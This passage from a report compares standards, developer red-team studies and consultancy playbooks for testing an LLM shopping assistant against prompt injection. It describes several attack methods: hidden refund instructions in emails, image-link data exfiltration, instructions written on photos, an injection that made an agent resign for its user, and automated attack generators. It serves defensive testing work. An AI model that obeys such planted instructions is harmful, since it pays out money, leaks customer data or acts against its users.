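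ETSI has already paired a document of baseline requirements for smart home devices, such as avoiding easily guessed passwords, with one that gives assessors a method for checking them. Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI's consumer IoT cybersecurity 'conformance assessments'* describes both documents. Germany's information security agency says that the second makes test results comparable. TS 104 216 could make results comparable for provisions 5.2.5-2 and 5.1.2-2 if it specified what evidence assessors should ask for.

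TS 104 216 was still in development in January 2026, according to a Wired-GOV article, and there was no sign of a published version by October. EN 304 223 nevertheless refers to it in the present tense, as if assessors could already use it. A supplier who claims to have passed an assessment under TS 104 216 should be able to show which draft the assessor used.

ETSI TS 104 008, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), is a general framework for checking AI systems repeatedly while they are in use. It doesn't replace the missing checks for EN 304 223.

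### The World Digital Technology Academy's standard

The World Digital Technology Academy's *Generative AI Application Security Testing and Validation Standard* (2024) covers applications that companies build on top of a large language model, as the shop did. Its sections run from choosing a model, through the search index and tools, to handling replies. It includes tests for excessive agency and, like the Japanese institute's guide, warns against relying only on tests of the model.

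The document has "standard" in its title, but it has less formal backing than an ISO or ETSI standard. The academy is a non-governmental organisation that describes itself as "aligned with the United Nations framework", but this isn't evidence that the UN reviewed the document. National standards bodies didn't vote on it, and an auditor who requires an ISO, IEC or European standard has no reason to accept it as a substitute.

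The WDTA document has experienced authors. WDTA lists people from OpenAI and Anthropic as co-chairs of the working group, and people from Nvidia, Meta, OWASP and NIST among the lead authors, though this doesn't mean their employers endorse the text. The first lead author, Ken Huang, also led the Cloud Security Alliance's guide to testing agents, so agreement between the two documents isn't independent confirmation.

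The shop could use the standard as a source of test ideas, as it would a community guide. The standard dates from April 2024, before MCP existed, so a tester needs something newer for agents that reach their tools through MCP.

### Price, pace and level of detail

ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 costs 159 Swiss francs for 34 pages, and the standards it builds on cost extra. This is little compared with the cost of a two-week test, but it matters more to a shop owner who only wants to check a supplier's claim that its work is "aligned with ISO/IEC 42119" and has to buy the document to see what that involves. A free sample of the final draft includes the contents list and introduction, which are enough to tell that the document isn't a collection of attacks. ETSI's standards are free, so anyone can look up provision 5.2.5-2.

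Formal standards also tend to be slow. By August 2026, part 7 had been a registered project for 16 months, during which OWASP released its AI Testing Guide, its agentic Top 10, the AISVS and a draft of the Manual. ETSI was faster, turning its technical specification into a European Standard in eight months. Slow revision is useful for contracts, because a clause that names a MITRE technique can go out of date within a month, while the text of TS 42119-2 will probably stay the same for years.

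When a standard is slow to update, leaving out particular attacks can keep it from going out of date, but also makes it less helpful to testers. According to the proposal for part 8, TS 42119-2 provides only high-level guidance and leaves a gap for generative AI. A tester could identify the risks, choose a security test and fill in every template, yet test the system with only one generic injection email, sent once.

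Supporters can answer that a process standard doesn't need to contain attacks, because testers can take those from elsewhere. This works for the shop as long as the contract supplies the missing details, so that the two firms bidding for the work quote for the same test. The contract could say, "Document the test as ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 requires. Run AITG-APP-02 by email and attachment, with 20 different emails sent ten times each. Report refund requests and payments separately."

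## Testing methods published by AI developers' own red teams

Several companies that build large AI models have published accounts of their red teams' work. These teams write attacks all year, know their products from the inside, and can retrain a model after breaking it, so an outside tester can copy only some of what they do. Their accounts may also be biased because the teams work for the companies that sell the products.

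### Microsoft's threat model

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft drew on more than 80 red-team exercises covering over 100 products. They describe each attack in five parts: the system under test, the actor the testers imitate, the technique, the weakness that lets it work, and the impact. The actor doesn't have to be hostile, because an ordinary question can also lead to harm. The table applies the five parts to the shop.

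| Part | Refund email | Wrong returns deadline |
|---|---|---|
| System | The assistant, mailbox, refund tool and payment software | The assistant and its help documents |
| Actor | A customer who kept his shoes | An honest customer asking about returns |
| Weakness | The refund tool stays available while the model reads outside email | The search index contains an old page |
| Technique | Instructions in white text | None, only a normal question |
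| Impact | The shop pays for an unreturned order | The customer misses her refund |

Weakness and impact have separate rows, so testers can record that email 7 fools the model but has caused no harm so far, without arguing over whether the test "passed".

In one case study, the team tested a model that takes a picture and a text prompt together. The model usually refused typed requests for help with something illegal, but it often complied when testers wrote the same kind of request across the picture. If the shop lets customers send photos of damaged shoes, its tester should write a refund instruction on one of the photos.

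In another, the team tested whether an LLM could run a scam by voice. The testers wrote a prompt that assured the model nobody would be harmed and described ways to persuade people. They then connected the model to software that converts text to natural-sounding speech and speech to text. The resulting prototype could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. The team did not measure how many people it would fool. A fixed set of text prompts would probably have missed this danger, which came from combining the model with ordinary tools.

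### The eight lessons

In short, the paper's lessons are:

1. Learn what the system can do and where people will use it. A model that understands Base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits, can obey instructions hidden in that form. A weaker model may see only nonsense.
2. Try simple attacks before mathematical ones. Calculating an attack from a model's internal values is expensive, and rewording a prompt often works.
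3. Don't mistake a benchmark for a red team, since it covers only harms that somebody has already defined.
4. Automate to cover more ground. Microsoft's team released PyRIT, a free tool that sends prompts in bulk, rewrites them and scores the replies.
5. Keep people involved, including people who know the relevant subject, language and culture.
6. Expect harmful content to be common and hard to measure, partly because innocent users trigger it too.
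7. Look for old security flaws as well as new ones. The outdated copy of FFmpeg was an old one.
8. Don't expect to finish. Repeated rounds of attack and repair can make an attack cost more than it earns.

These lessons come from experience, and the paper offers little evidence to check them against. It describes five case studies but doesn't count how often a simple attack was enough. Microsoft's later taxonomy of agent failures doesn't include such a count either. The second lesson is good advice on where to start, but it isn't evidence that harder attacks would find little more.

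### Attackers that learn from failure

Staff at Google DeepMind found their first successful prompt injections against the Gemini models by hand. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) explains that manual work then couldn't keep up because Gemini's answers varied and new versions arrived quickly, so the team built software that writes attacks and improves them.

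In a typical test, the user asks Gemini to summarise an email, and the earlier conversation includes an invented passport number. The email contains an instruction to send that number to the attacker. The attack counts as a success only if Gemini calls the email tool with the attacker's address and the correct number. The team wrote 2,000 invented conversations for each scenario and held some back to test attacks on conversations that had not been used to develop them.

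Three programs searched for attacks:

- TAP has a language model write attack emails, keeps those that bring Gemini's output closest to the desired tool call, and builds new ones from them.
- Actor-Critic has one model write attacks while another suggests improvements, using the probability that Gemini assigns to the harmful call.
- Beam Search adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps any that raise that probability.

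In every scenario, at least one attack program succeeded on over 70% of test conversations against an undefended Gemini 2.0. A highly successful attack could cost less than $10 to produce.

Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks of this kind. Attacks written for the old model had worked 92% of the time against it, but worked 18% of the time against the new one. When the team ran its attack programs directly against the new model, TAP succeeded 53.6% of the time in an email scenario and 94.6% of the time in a calendar scenario. The sets of scenarios differed, so the size of the gap between the 18% and these higher rates is uncertain. But Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the new model's security if they had stopped at the first result. CAISI's hijacking tests had supported the same conclusion.

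The team also tried placing a warning after the untrusted text that told the model not to reveal private information. The warning and the new training together cut TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario to 6.2%. Describing prompt injection before the untrusted text was much less effective. The shop could try adding such a reminder after each email, but a 6.2% success rate is still too high to rely on when an attacker can keep sending emails.

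The published results omit two things that matter to the shop. They don't cover the model with the extra protections in Google's products, and they don't include attacks that trigger payments. The team tested payment attacks but left out the results because it considered the published ones representative, so readers can't check whether that holds for refunds.

OpenAI has gone further in using its inside access. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model trained to attack Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding successful attacks. Before settling on an attack, the model can test a draft in a simulator and read all of the target agent's actions and reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders.

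In one attack found by OpenAI's automated attacker, a malicious email told the Atlas agent to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI says the attacker also found strategies that human testers and outside reports had missed, and that it used the results to train and release a more resistant version of the agent. It gives no attack success rate before or after, so it is unclear how much safer Atlas became.

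### What the published rates measure

Anthropic publishes more figures. A system card is the safety document that a developer releases with a model, and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, reports prompt injection separately for each kind of work. These are the results with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting:

| Kind of work | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | With added safeguards |
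|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Clicking through a computer's screen | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

Both columns matter because only about 45 of the 8,000 coding attempts succeeded, but they did so across a third of the scenarios. No browsing attempts succeeded, but if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what users encounter, up to about 2% of such scenarios could still be open to the same attackers, at 95% confidence.

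In the coding test, the attacker practised on the same scenarios against earlier models before Anthropic used it against Opus 5. Google got its misleading 18% in much the same way, so the coding figures may be too low. In the test on a computer's screen, the attacker practised directly on the test cases. Anthropic argues that all these tests favour the attacker, because a real one doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with each attempt. That argument is reasonable for a private coding project but weaker for the shop, whose support address anyone can email.

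Anthropic's safeguards inspect incoming content and, in some products, block dangerous tool calls. VentureBeat, which compared four developers in 2026, warns that companies renting the model through Anthropic's programming interface don't get these safeguards. The shop rents its model that way, so the column of figures without safeguards applies to it unless it adds its own. Anthropic's prompt injection tables don't show how often the safeguards block legitimate work.

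Other developers report different measures. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives a single score for resisting known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services. The score was 0.963, down from 0.998 for an earlier model. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, roughly eighteenfold. The score isn't comparable to Anthropic's browsing figure because OpenAI used known attacks.

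Meta's published method tests protective software around a model. One part, PromptGuard 2, looks for injected text, and another, AlignmentCheck, audits what the agent does. VentureBeat reports that together they cut attack success on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. AgentDojo's attacks are public, so this result shows that the software stops most familiar attacks, but not how well it would stop attacks written for it. In CAISI's tests, tailored attacks worked far better than familiar ones.

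Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's comparison of models on a benchmark built with Gray Swan and the British and American AI security bodies. Within 15 attempts, an attacker had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Schneier concludes that developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks, though general prevention remains impossible. The outside partners make the figures more credible, but Anthropic ran and published the comparison. It tested its own models without added safeguards and the others in their public versions, which if anything put its own at a disadvantage.

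### Reports without rates

NVIDIA's red team has tested dozens of applications and published its three most significant findings in October 2025. It doesn't say which applications had each flaw, or how many.

Software that runs model-written code without isolating it can let an attacker who controls the model's output run commands on the server. NVIDIA advises developers to have the model choose from a fixed set of permitted functions instead.

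The second concerns search indexes. Some show users documents they aren't allowed to see, because the original permissions were wrong, the index didn't copy them, or a permission change was slow to reach the index. Others let almost anyone add text, as the shop's does when its assistant searches incoming email.

The third weakness is a web page that displays whatever links and images the model produces. An injected instruction can make the assistant add an image whose web address points to the attacker's server and contains the customer's details. The browser loads the image automatically, which sends the details to the attacker without the customer clicking anything. Researchers have known about this attack since 2023, and NVIDIA's team still finds applications vulnerable to it.

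*Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google tests its office software. Google collects attacks from human testers, automated tools, paid outside researchers and public reports. It generates variants of each attack and runs them against products such as Gmail with a given defence on and then off, a comparison worth copying. The post reports that attacks now succeed less often, but its only figure, a 75% increase in the generation of synthetic data, does not measure security.

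### Where the developers and the public guides differ

Among the public guides, the OWASP AI Exchange begins with known attacks, while the Japanese institute's guide begins with what could go wrong. The developers' methods differ in the same way. Microsoft starts from the possible damage, and NVIDIA's framework starts from the risks its organisation wants to remove. Shi's team chooses one harmful tool call and uses software to search for words that cause it. Gavish's colleagues start from a catalogue of attacks because they have to protect many products against every attack they hear of. The shop should start from the possible damage and then borrow techniques from the lists of known attacks.

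Several guides recommend software for sending attacks and judging results. Google and OpenAI also use software to invent attacks. Some developers rely more on people. Researchers from NVIDIA and three other institutions studied how people red team LLMs, described it as manual, exploratory work, and listed 35 techniques. NVIDIA uses human red teaming when it decides whether to release a model. OpenAI has also used people heavily. VentureBeat reports that more than 400 outside testers spent over 5,000 hours on the original GPT-5, or about 12 hours each. OpenAI's claim that its automated attacker found things people had missed is plausible, but OpenAI doesn't say how much time the attacker or the people had.

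Microsoft and NVIDIA emphasize simple attacks, while Google and Anthropic emphasize attackers that adapt. Much of this difference comes from what they test. Microsoft and NVIDIA often examine whole applications, where an old flaw in ordinary software may be the easiest way in. Google and Anthropic test models that they have trained to resist familiar attacks.

Adaptive attacks don't have to be complicated either. In the calendar scenario, the success rate of Beam Search, which uses random tokens, fell from 98.6% on Gemini 2.0 to zero on Gemini 2.5. TAP, which writes ordinary sentences and tries repeatedly, still reached 94.6%. In the last attack stage of the Japanese institute's public guide, testers adapt manually by revising their emails in response to what the application does.

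### What an outside tester can use in two weeks

Developers' reports on their own models can overstate everyday risk, because inside access makes their red teams stronger than most outside attackers. They can also understate it, because companies choose what to publish. Results that embarrass the publisher, such as Google's 94.6% attack success rate, therefore deserve more trust than general claims of improvement.

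If the shop's tester has the system prompt, the tool definitions and the logs, but no source code, he can use a version of TAP, which needs only the model's output. He can't read the model's private reasoning or retrain the model, and the model service may hide the probabilities that Actor-Critic and Beam Search need. Google's TAP runs on Gemini 2.5 took 2,160 queries per scenario. At five seconds each, that many queries would take about three hours on the staging copy, if the AI developer's terms and request limits allow them.

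He could spend the time this way:

- On the first two days, he tests for NVIDIA's findings. He has the shop's page display a reply containing an image from a server he controls, and checks whether his browser contacts that server. He searches the index as different users, and asks the developers whether anything runs code that the model wrote.
- For the next three days he tries simple attacks by chat, email, attachment and photo.
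- During the second week he gives a language model the emails that came closest to a refund request, together with the logged output, and asks for better ones. He repeats this for several rounds, then tries the best emails on orders and conversations that he held back.
- He switches each defence off in turn on the staging copy, and records how the refund requests change.

The shop's plan allows two more weeks for repairs. The tester should save a day or two for that period to write new attacks against the repaired assistant.

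If two weeks of this testing produce no refund request, that is weaker evidence about the model than a clean result from the developer's own attacker. However, the shop's test covers its system prompt, mail software and refund tool, which the developer never tested. The shop should ask the developer how often attacks succeed without safeguards on work like reading email, when the attacker has practised on the current model. If the developer has no such figure, that part of the testing is left to the shop.

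## Testing playbooks published by security consultancies

Security firms' websites offer plenty of free help to organizations that must do their own testing. Some firms publish a series on their method, some walk readers through an OWASP guide, and some share payloads (ready-made attack texts). A firm may also keep part of its method private. Heinzelmann and Port (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure*, describe examining new AI features in products partly to improve the internal testing guidelines of their firm, ERNW.

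### NVISO's series

NVISO planned a five-part series. Part 1, from March 2026, explains why conventional testing doesn't suit AI, and part 2, from May, shows where to look for attacks. Parts 3 and 4 are due to work through eleven examples, including a support chatbot and a search over help documents. Part 5 is due to match threats to checks and to entries in the OWASP and MITRE lists. NVISO's list of posts on the subject shows only the first two parts, so most of the examples and the full matching of threats to checks aren't available.

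In part 1, NVISO argues that varied output is a strength of language models and that developers shouldn't try to remove it. Developers should instead put fixed rules around the model, and testers should check that the rules hold. A tester can't list every good summary of a customer's email but can list what no summary may contain, such as another customer's address.

This is good advice, but NVISO is wrong to suggest that a fully deterministic model would start to look like traditional automation, limited to paths somebody had defined. A model that always picked the most likely next token would still answer emails nobody had planned for, and some of those emails would fool it. The shop needs the rules because attackers can write endless different emails, and removing the randomness wouldn't change that.

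Bahmad (2026), in *Attack surfaces and the checkpoint flow*, the second part, places the rules at three checkpoints. He has separate checks for older kinds of machine learning, such as a fraud detector that scores payments. These are the ones for LLM applications:

| Checkpoint | What to check | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Length, known attack phrases, login and request limits | A 50-page chat message never reaches the model |
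| Processing | The documents, saved data and tool values that the model works with | The model sees only this customer's orders |
| Output | Length, secrets, forbidden text and tool calls | The software stops a reply that contains a password |

Bahmad's main example is a support bot whose developers tested its input by attacking the chat thoroughly and its output by scanning replies for private data, but didn't test its processing. An attacker who could edit the bot's document store added a page with a hidden instruction, and the bot later retrieved that page when a user asked an ordinary question.

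He compares this with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025 and was rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. The attacker only had to email the victim. When Copilot later retrieved the email, hidden instructions in it made Copilot send data from Outlook, Teams and other services to the attacker.

The processing checkpoint is the most useful idea in the series, because a tester who reads only the chat and the replies never sees what the search added in between. But the post has problems that a tester should know about before copying from it:

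- In the story, the developers' scan of the replies misses the stolen identifiers. At the end of the post, Bahmad credits the same kind of scan with catching them, without explaining what changed.
- His sample code calls the model first and checks the retrieved passages afterwards, though his text says that the check should come first. The late check could still hold back a reply, but an agent that uses tools while it works might already have acted.
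- He wants software to reject any passage that contains text resembling an instruction. Help pages consist largely of instructions, such as "Send the parcel back within 30 days." A tester should run such a filter on the shop's real help pages first and count how many it blocks.
- He gives no number of attempts and no success rate. The checkpoints are controls for a running application, so the tester still has to design the attacks that try them out.

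### WithSecure's tutorial and HiddenLayer's advice

Capitella, in *Spikee*, a tutorial for the security firm WithSecure, attacks a demonstration webmail program with a button that summarises the inbox. One email in the inbox contains a link for resetting a password. The attacker's email tells the model to add an image to the summary and to put the reset code in the image's web address. He proceeds as follows:

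1. He picks this one harm, because thousands of general attacks would be slow and expensive.
2. He writes the instruction and chooses a canary, a string that will appear in the summary if the attack works.
3. Spikee, the firm's free tool, combines the instruction with an ordinary email and a set of known attack wordings, which produces 60 emails.
4. He sends each one to the summary function along with two ordinary emails, one of which contains the reset code.
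5. The tool searches every summary for the canary and reports the attack success rate.

The attack worked in 19 of the 60 cases, or 32%. Capitella also breaks the result down by wording. One wording worked both times he used it, but two attempts are too few to rank it, since its true success rate could be as low as 16%. The breakdown is most useful for choosing which wordings to test again.

He warns that a low rate doesn't mean an application is secure, because the tool didn't adapt its attacks to the replies. The tool's current documentation, Reversec's *Simple Prompt Injection Kit for Evaluation and Exploitation*, describes attacks that do adapt, as well as attacks that run over several turns.

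Two reports that use Spikee can be hard to compare if their "attempts" settings differ. Reversec defines this setting as the number of retries "until a successful response is received". If that means a successful attack, an email that works 2% of the time would count as a success 18% of the time with ten attempts (1 − 0.98^10). Reports should therefore state the number of attempts.

HiddenLayer, which sells AI security services, advises on how to organise the work but doesn't give test steps. It recommends a playbook that lists techniques for each objective, with sample prompts for less experienced testers. It warns that instructing a language model to write attacks can take longer than attacking the application by hand. That matters in a short test, though Google's results suggest the effort is worthwhile against a model trained to resist familiar attacks. HiddenLayer recommends giving clients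 every prompt, reply and tool so that they can repeat the attacks after a repair, but it doesn't say how many attempts to make or what result counts as a pass.

The consultancy cirosec reviews the source code and settings layer by layer instead of sending attacks in batches to see which ones work. WithSecure's *Multi-Chain Prompt Injection Attacks* covers applications that pass a message through several model calls, where an attack may have to survive rewriting by the first model to reach the second.

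### Walkthroughs of OWASP guides

Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, written for the security firm SecureLayer7, and Astra's *How to Use the OWASP AI Testing Guide to Pentest AI Applications* cover the same OWASP guide but set out different steps. Srivastava starts by listing the organisation's AI systems, then sorts them by type, works out the threats, tests the guide's four layers, collects evidence and retests. Astra starts with reconnaissance, then tests for poisoned training data, inputs that fool a model, prompt injection, reconstruction of training data, model theft, and flaws in the supporting software.

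Srivastava's steps suit the shop better. Several of Astra's steps require access to a model's training or involve trying to copy the model, so they concern the AI developer more than a shop that rents one. Astra also includes a table that matches the work to the phases of the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), which could help a firm that already uses PTES in its reports.

Neither set of steps refers to OWASP's 32 tests by their identifiers, so a tester who followed either one would have to go back to the original to say which OWASP tests they had run. Srivastava's example is close to the shop's problem. A customer demands the system prompt and a refund without verification, but the example uses only one direct message, sent once.

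Sauter's *OWASP Red Teaming*, written for Promptfoo, a company that makes testing software, introduces the GenAI Red Teaming Guide. Much of her advice comes with settings that readers can run, but only in Promptfoo's software. She suggests running a test automatically whenever a developer changes the prompt file.

### The same task in five playbooks

The playbooks differ in how much they would help the shop's tester find out whether an instruction planted in a help page can steer the assistant.

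| Playbook | What to do | Sign of a successful attack | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahmad | Check each passage before the model reads it | A passage comes from the wrong customer's data or looks like an instruction | Planting a page, and the number of attempts |
| Capitella | Hide instructions in a document and send it to the model | The canary appears in the reply | The search index, and languages other than English |
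| Srivastava | Add a test document that contains malicious instructions | The application treats them as trusted | Wording, number of attempts, and how to recognise "trusted" |
| Astra | Write a script that asks for a summary of a web page | None given | The contents of the page |
| Sauter | Check answers against the retrieved text, and run Promptfoo's data poisoning test | The software's verdict | A way to do it without the software |

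HiddenLayer's article has no steps for this task.

Capitella's version comes closest to a complete test, but it passes its documents directly to the model. In the shop's assistant, the search index first has to retrieve a help page, and it may split the page into passages, separating the attacker's instruction from the text that makes the page match a question. The tester can cover that step with the OWASP AI Exchange's test for RAG. The tester should add one altered page at a time, because 60 would compete with each other in the search results.

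Sauter recommends checking, among other things, whether the retrieved text is relevant to the question and whether it supports the answer. Both checks can give a false sense of security if an attacker has altered the text. For example, if the attacker changes the returns deadline on a shop's help page, the assistant can repeat the false deadline and pass both checks. Detecting the error requires comparing the answer with the shop's real policy.

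### Payload collections

The *LLM Top 10 Pentest Playbook* contains more than 200 payloads, or attack texts, sorted by the entries in OWASP's 2025 risk list. Spikee also comes with sets of payloads. Some sets have a year and month in their names, so testers can tell roughly how old they are.

Ready-made attack sets save time at the start of a test. Quarkslab's *From Prompt to Pwned* describes testers running one of Spikee's sets against a client's application, reading the replies for signs of weakness, and then looking for ways to combine what they found with ordinary web vulnerabilities. Finding no weaknesses with such a set is much weaker evidence about an application's security than finding one, as CAISI's comparison of public and tailored attacks showed.

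### Errors that pass from one summary to the next

Playbook writers often rely on other summaries, which can spread old or mistaken figures. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives the November 2025 release's count of 84 techniques, although the same page mentions updates up to February 2026. MITRE publishes the catalogue as a data file with a version number at the top, so anyone who needs a count can get it there.

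Summaries also disagree about what OWASP changed in its 2025 list. The *LLM Top 10 Pentest Playbook* marks unbounded consumption as new, while a post on DEV Community, a site where programmers publish articles, correctly describes it as a wider version of the earlier entry on denial of service. A tester who relied on the playbook might discard older denial-of-service tests that still apply.

Some figures have no traceable source. DEV Community's *Why Traditional Security Testing Misses 70% of AI Attack Surface* bases its 70% figure on the writer's experience reviewing assessments. The opening doesn't explain how to measure an attack surface as a percentage, so a tester shouldn't repeat the figure to a client.

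### How to judge a playbook

A tester can check a playbook in about an hour, and the same questions work for a buyer whose supplier cites one.

1. **Who wrote it, and when?** HiddenLayer's article shows neither an author nor a date. Even a recent text can go out of date quickly. Part 1 of NVISO's series says that the main duties for high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU had moved them to December 2027 and August 2028.
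2. **Which version of a guide does it cite?** Bahmad uses LLM05 for improper output handling, as in OWASP's 2025 list. In the August 2026 list, that number belongs to data and model poisoning. He also cites version 1.0 of the AISVS in a post dated a month before OWASP released it, so his chapter references need checking against the final text.
3. **Can a stranger repeat one of its tests?** The tester should pick one and look for the exact input, the place to send it, the number of attempts and the result that counts as a success. Capitella supplies most of this, including the commands. Srivastava's line about a test document supplies almost none.
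4. **What is the firm selling?** SecureLayer7 and HiddenLayer end with offers of their services, and Astra puts advertisements for its scanner between the steps. Bishop Fox's *AI LLM Testing DataSheet* is simply a sales document, though its list of what the firm needs from a client before testing is useful. An offer doesn't make the advice wrong. The warning sign is a playbook that describes the danger in detail and leaves out the steps that the firm charges for.

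## Finding out what a guide leaves out

A tester can complete every step of a guide and still miss a risk that the guide doesn't mention. To find such omissions, the tester has to compare the guide with another source, such as a second guide or a list of the components in the organization's own system. People who compare guides often publish the result as a crosswalk, a table that matches the entries of one framework to those of another.

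### How people make crosswalks

Companies use crosswalks mostly to avoid doing the same work twice. If the shop has already shown one customer how it limits refunds, it can use a crosswalk to find which entries in another framework the same evidence might satisfy. Crosswalks can also show gaps, if their makers looked for them.

*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) is a NIST method for making crosswalks. According to a summary by Cyber Compliance Watch, the makers first decide who will use the crosswalk, which document they are mapping to which, and what kinds of relationship they will record. Crosswalker, a small open-source project on mapping, lists five relationships from the NIST method: two entries can be equivalent, intersect or be unrelated, or one can be a subset or a superset of the other.

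OWASP's entry on excessive agency and MITRE's technique *AI Agent Tool Invocation* overlap only partly, though a simple crosswalk would match them because both apply to the shop's refund tool. OWASP's entry covers an assistant that has more power than it needs, which can cause trouble without any attacker, for example when the assistant pays the same refund twice. MITRE's covers an attacker who uses a tool, which can happen even if the tool's permissions are sensible. A test of one entry therefore covers only part of the other.

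Looking for each item of an outside framework in a guide can reveal what the guide leaves out. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) does this with the 12 risk areas in NIST's generative AI profile (NIST AI 600-1). The taxonomy covers seven directly, four partially and one, intellectual property, not at all. Coverage is 58% if only direct matches count, and would have been 92% with partial matches included. Eticas had first mapped its own categories to outside frameworks, but that mapping couldn't reveal a category Eticas lacks, because a missing category has no row in the table. Eticas prefers to name a gap and send users to another framework for it.

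### Published crosswalks

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), released on 1 September, maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS, the EU AI Act and documents from NIST and ISO. It is the widest such mapping for LLM applications. A tester could use it to tell the shop's auditor which controls a finding concerns.

OWASP's crosswalk *AIUC-1* (2026), published on 25 May, is narrower in scope but searches more thoroughly for gaps. It maps AIUC-1, a set of requirements for AI agents, to OWASP's agentic Top 10 in both directions. It identifies eight areas where AIUC-1 may need new or expanded requirements, including agent identity, supply chain checks and containment while the agent runs. Containment matters to the shop because it limits the loss after email 7 has fooled the model. If a supplier says that its agent meets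 AIUC-1, the buyer should read those eight areas and ask what the supplier does about each.

Two other comparisons may be useful. In 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, which published the agent testing guide, asked for public comments on *AICM mapping to NIST 600-1*, which links its AI Controls Matrix to the NIST profile. It asked reviewers to check whether the matches were accurate and complete, since a crosswalk is a set of judgements. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) reconciles ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the EU AI Act. All three concern how an organisation manages AI, so that comparison would help the shop's managers more than its tester.

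### What academic comparisons have found

The largest comparison is by Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*. They scored 16 frameworks on a three-point scale against 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together. To get the threats, they gave a generative AI model 86 chapters of technical description and asked it what could go wrong. The model produced about 1,700 candidates. One certified professional did the first review, and the team sorted the threats into nine categories.

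OWASP's agentic work had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. Across all 16 frameworks, the weakest categories were non-determinism, with a mean score of 1.231, and data leakage, with 1.340. Five threats had no coverage in any framework.

The 65.3% seems to conflict with Nguyen and colleagues' other finding, also in the paper, that no framework covers a majority of any category. They are easier to reconcile if the scale runs from 1 (not covered) to 3 and the percentage is a share of the maximum score. A framework that mentioned none of the threats would then get 33%. On that reading, OWASP's average score is about 1.96, just under the 2 that the researchers set as the expected minimum, and its coverage is about 48% if "not covered" counts as zero.

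The list of threats also affects the scores. The researchers told the model to leave out risks that NIST's publications already cover, so any NIST document was bound to score badly. The result is decent evidence that guides contain little about agents working together, but it doesn't show which guide is best for the shop, which has one agent.

Smaller studies usually come from people who are proposing a list of their own, so it's no surprise that they find the existing ones incomplete. Their specific complaints are still worth checking:

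- *Securing AI Systems* (2025) names five attacks that it couldn't find in ATLAS, including prompt stealing and Rowhammer, which corrupts data in memory chips.
- *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) finds ATLAS incomplete on harmful content, attacks that use images or sound, and the coordination of agents. It adds that ATLAS relies on documented attacks and prescribes no controls.
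- *MCP-38* (2026) rates how specifically four frameworks deal with MCP: OWASP's agentic list gets "medium", its LLM list "low", and MITRE ATT&CK and NIST's framework "none".
- *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) compares published approaches on eight dimensions and includes its own proposal in the table.

These comparisons go out of date too. MITRE widened its coverage of agents after Cisco's report, and OWASP released the AISVS, which includes a chapter on MCP, three months after *MCP-38*.

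### A coverage table for the shop assistant

The tester can't answer the shop's own question from the published comparisons, so he needs a table built around the shop's assistant. The rows are the assistant's parts and the ways to attack them, and the columns are the four documents he is most likely to combine.

- **Named** means that the document raises the risk but gives no steps.
- **Requirement** means that it sets a condition for the application to meet.
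- **Steps** means that it tells the tester what to do but not what result counts as a failure.
- **Test** means that it gives both steps and a way to recognise a successful attack.

| Part or attack path | AI Testing Guide | AISVS | Starter Kit | Cloud Security Alliance guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund instruction in an email | Test (APP-02) | Requirement (ch. 2) | Test | Steps |
| Rights and approvals of the refund tool | Test (APP-06) | Requirement (ch. 5, 9) | Named | Steps |
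| Another customer's address in a reply | Test (APP-03) | Requirement (ch. 5, 8) | Test | Steps |
| Code in a reply runs in the browser | Test (APP-05) | Requirement (ch. 7) | – | – |
| Altered help page in the search index | Test (APP-08) | Requirement (ch. 8) | – | Steps |
| False note in saved memory | – | Requirement (ch. 8) | – | Steps |
| Fake message from a second agent | – | Requirement (ch. 9) | – | Steps |
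| Tampered tool on an MCP server | Test (INF-01) | Requirement (ch. 10) | – | Steps |
| Instruction written on a customer's photo | – | Requirement (ch. 2) | – | – |
| Script that runs up the model bill | Test (INF-02) | Requirement (ch. 9) | – | Steps |
| SQL injection on the order page | – | – | – | – |
| New version of the rented model | – | Requirement (ch. 3) | Named | – |

The table is a first pass, because its first column is based on the titles of OWASP's 32 tests and its second on the subjects of OWASP's 12 chapters. Before relying on a cell, the tester should read the test or individual requirement itself. A dash means that the document excludes the risk or has no test, chapter or category for it. The tester should still search the text before telling the shop that nothing in the document applies.

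### Why matching labels overstates coverage

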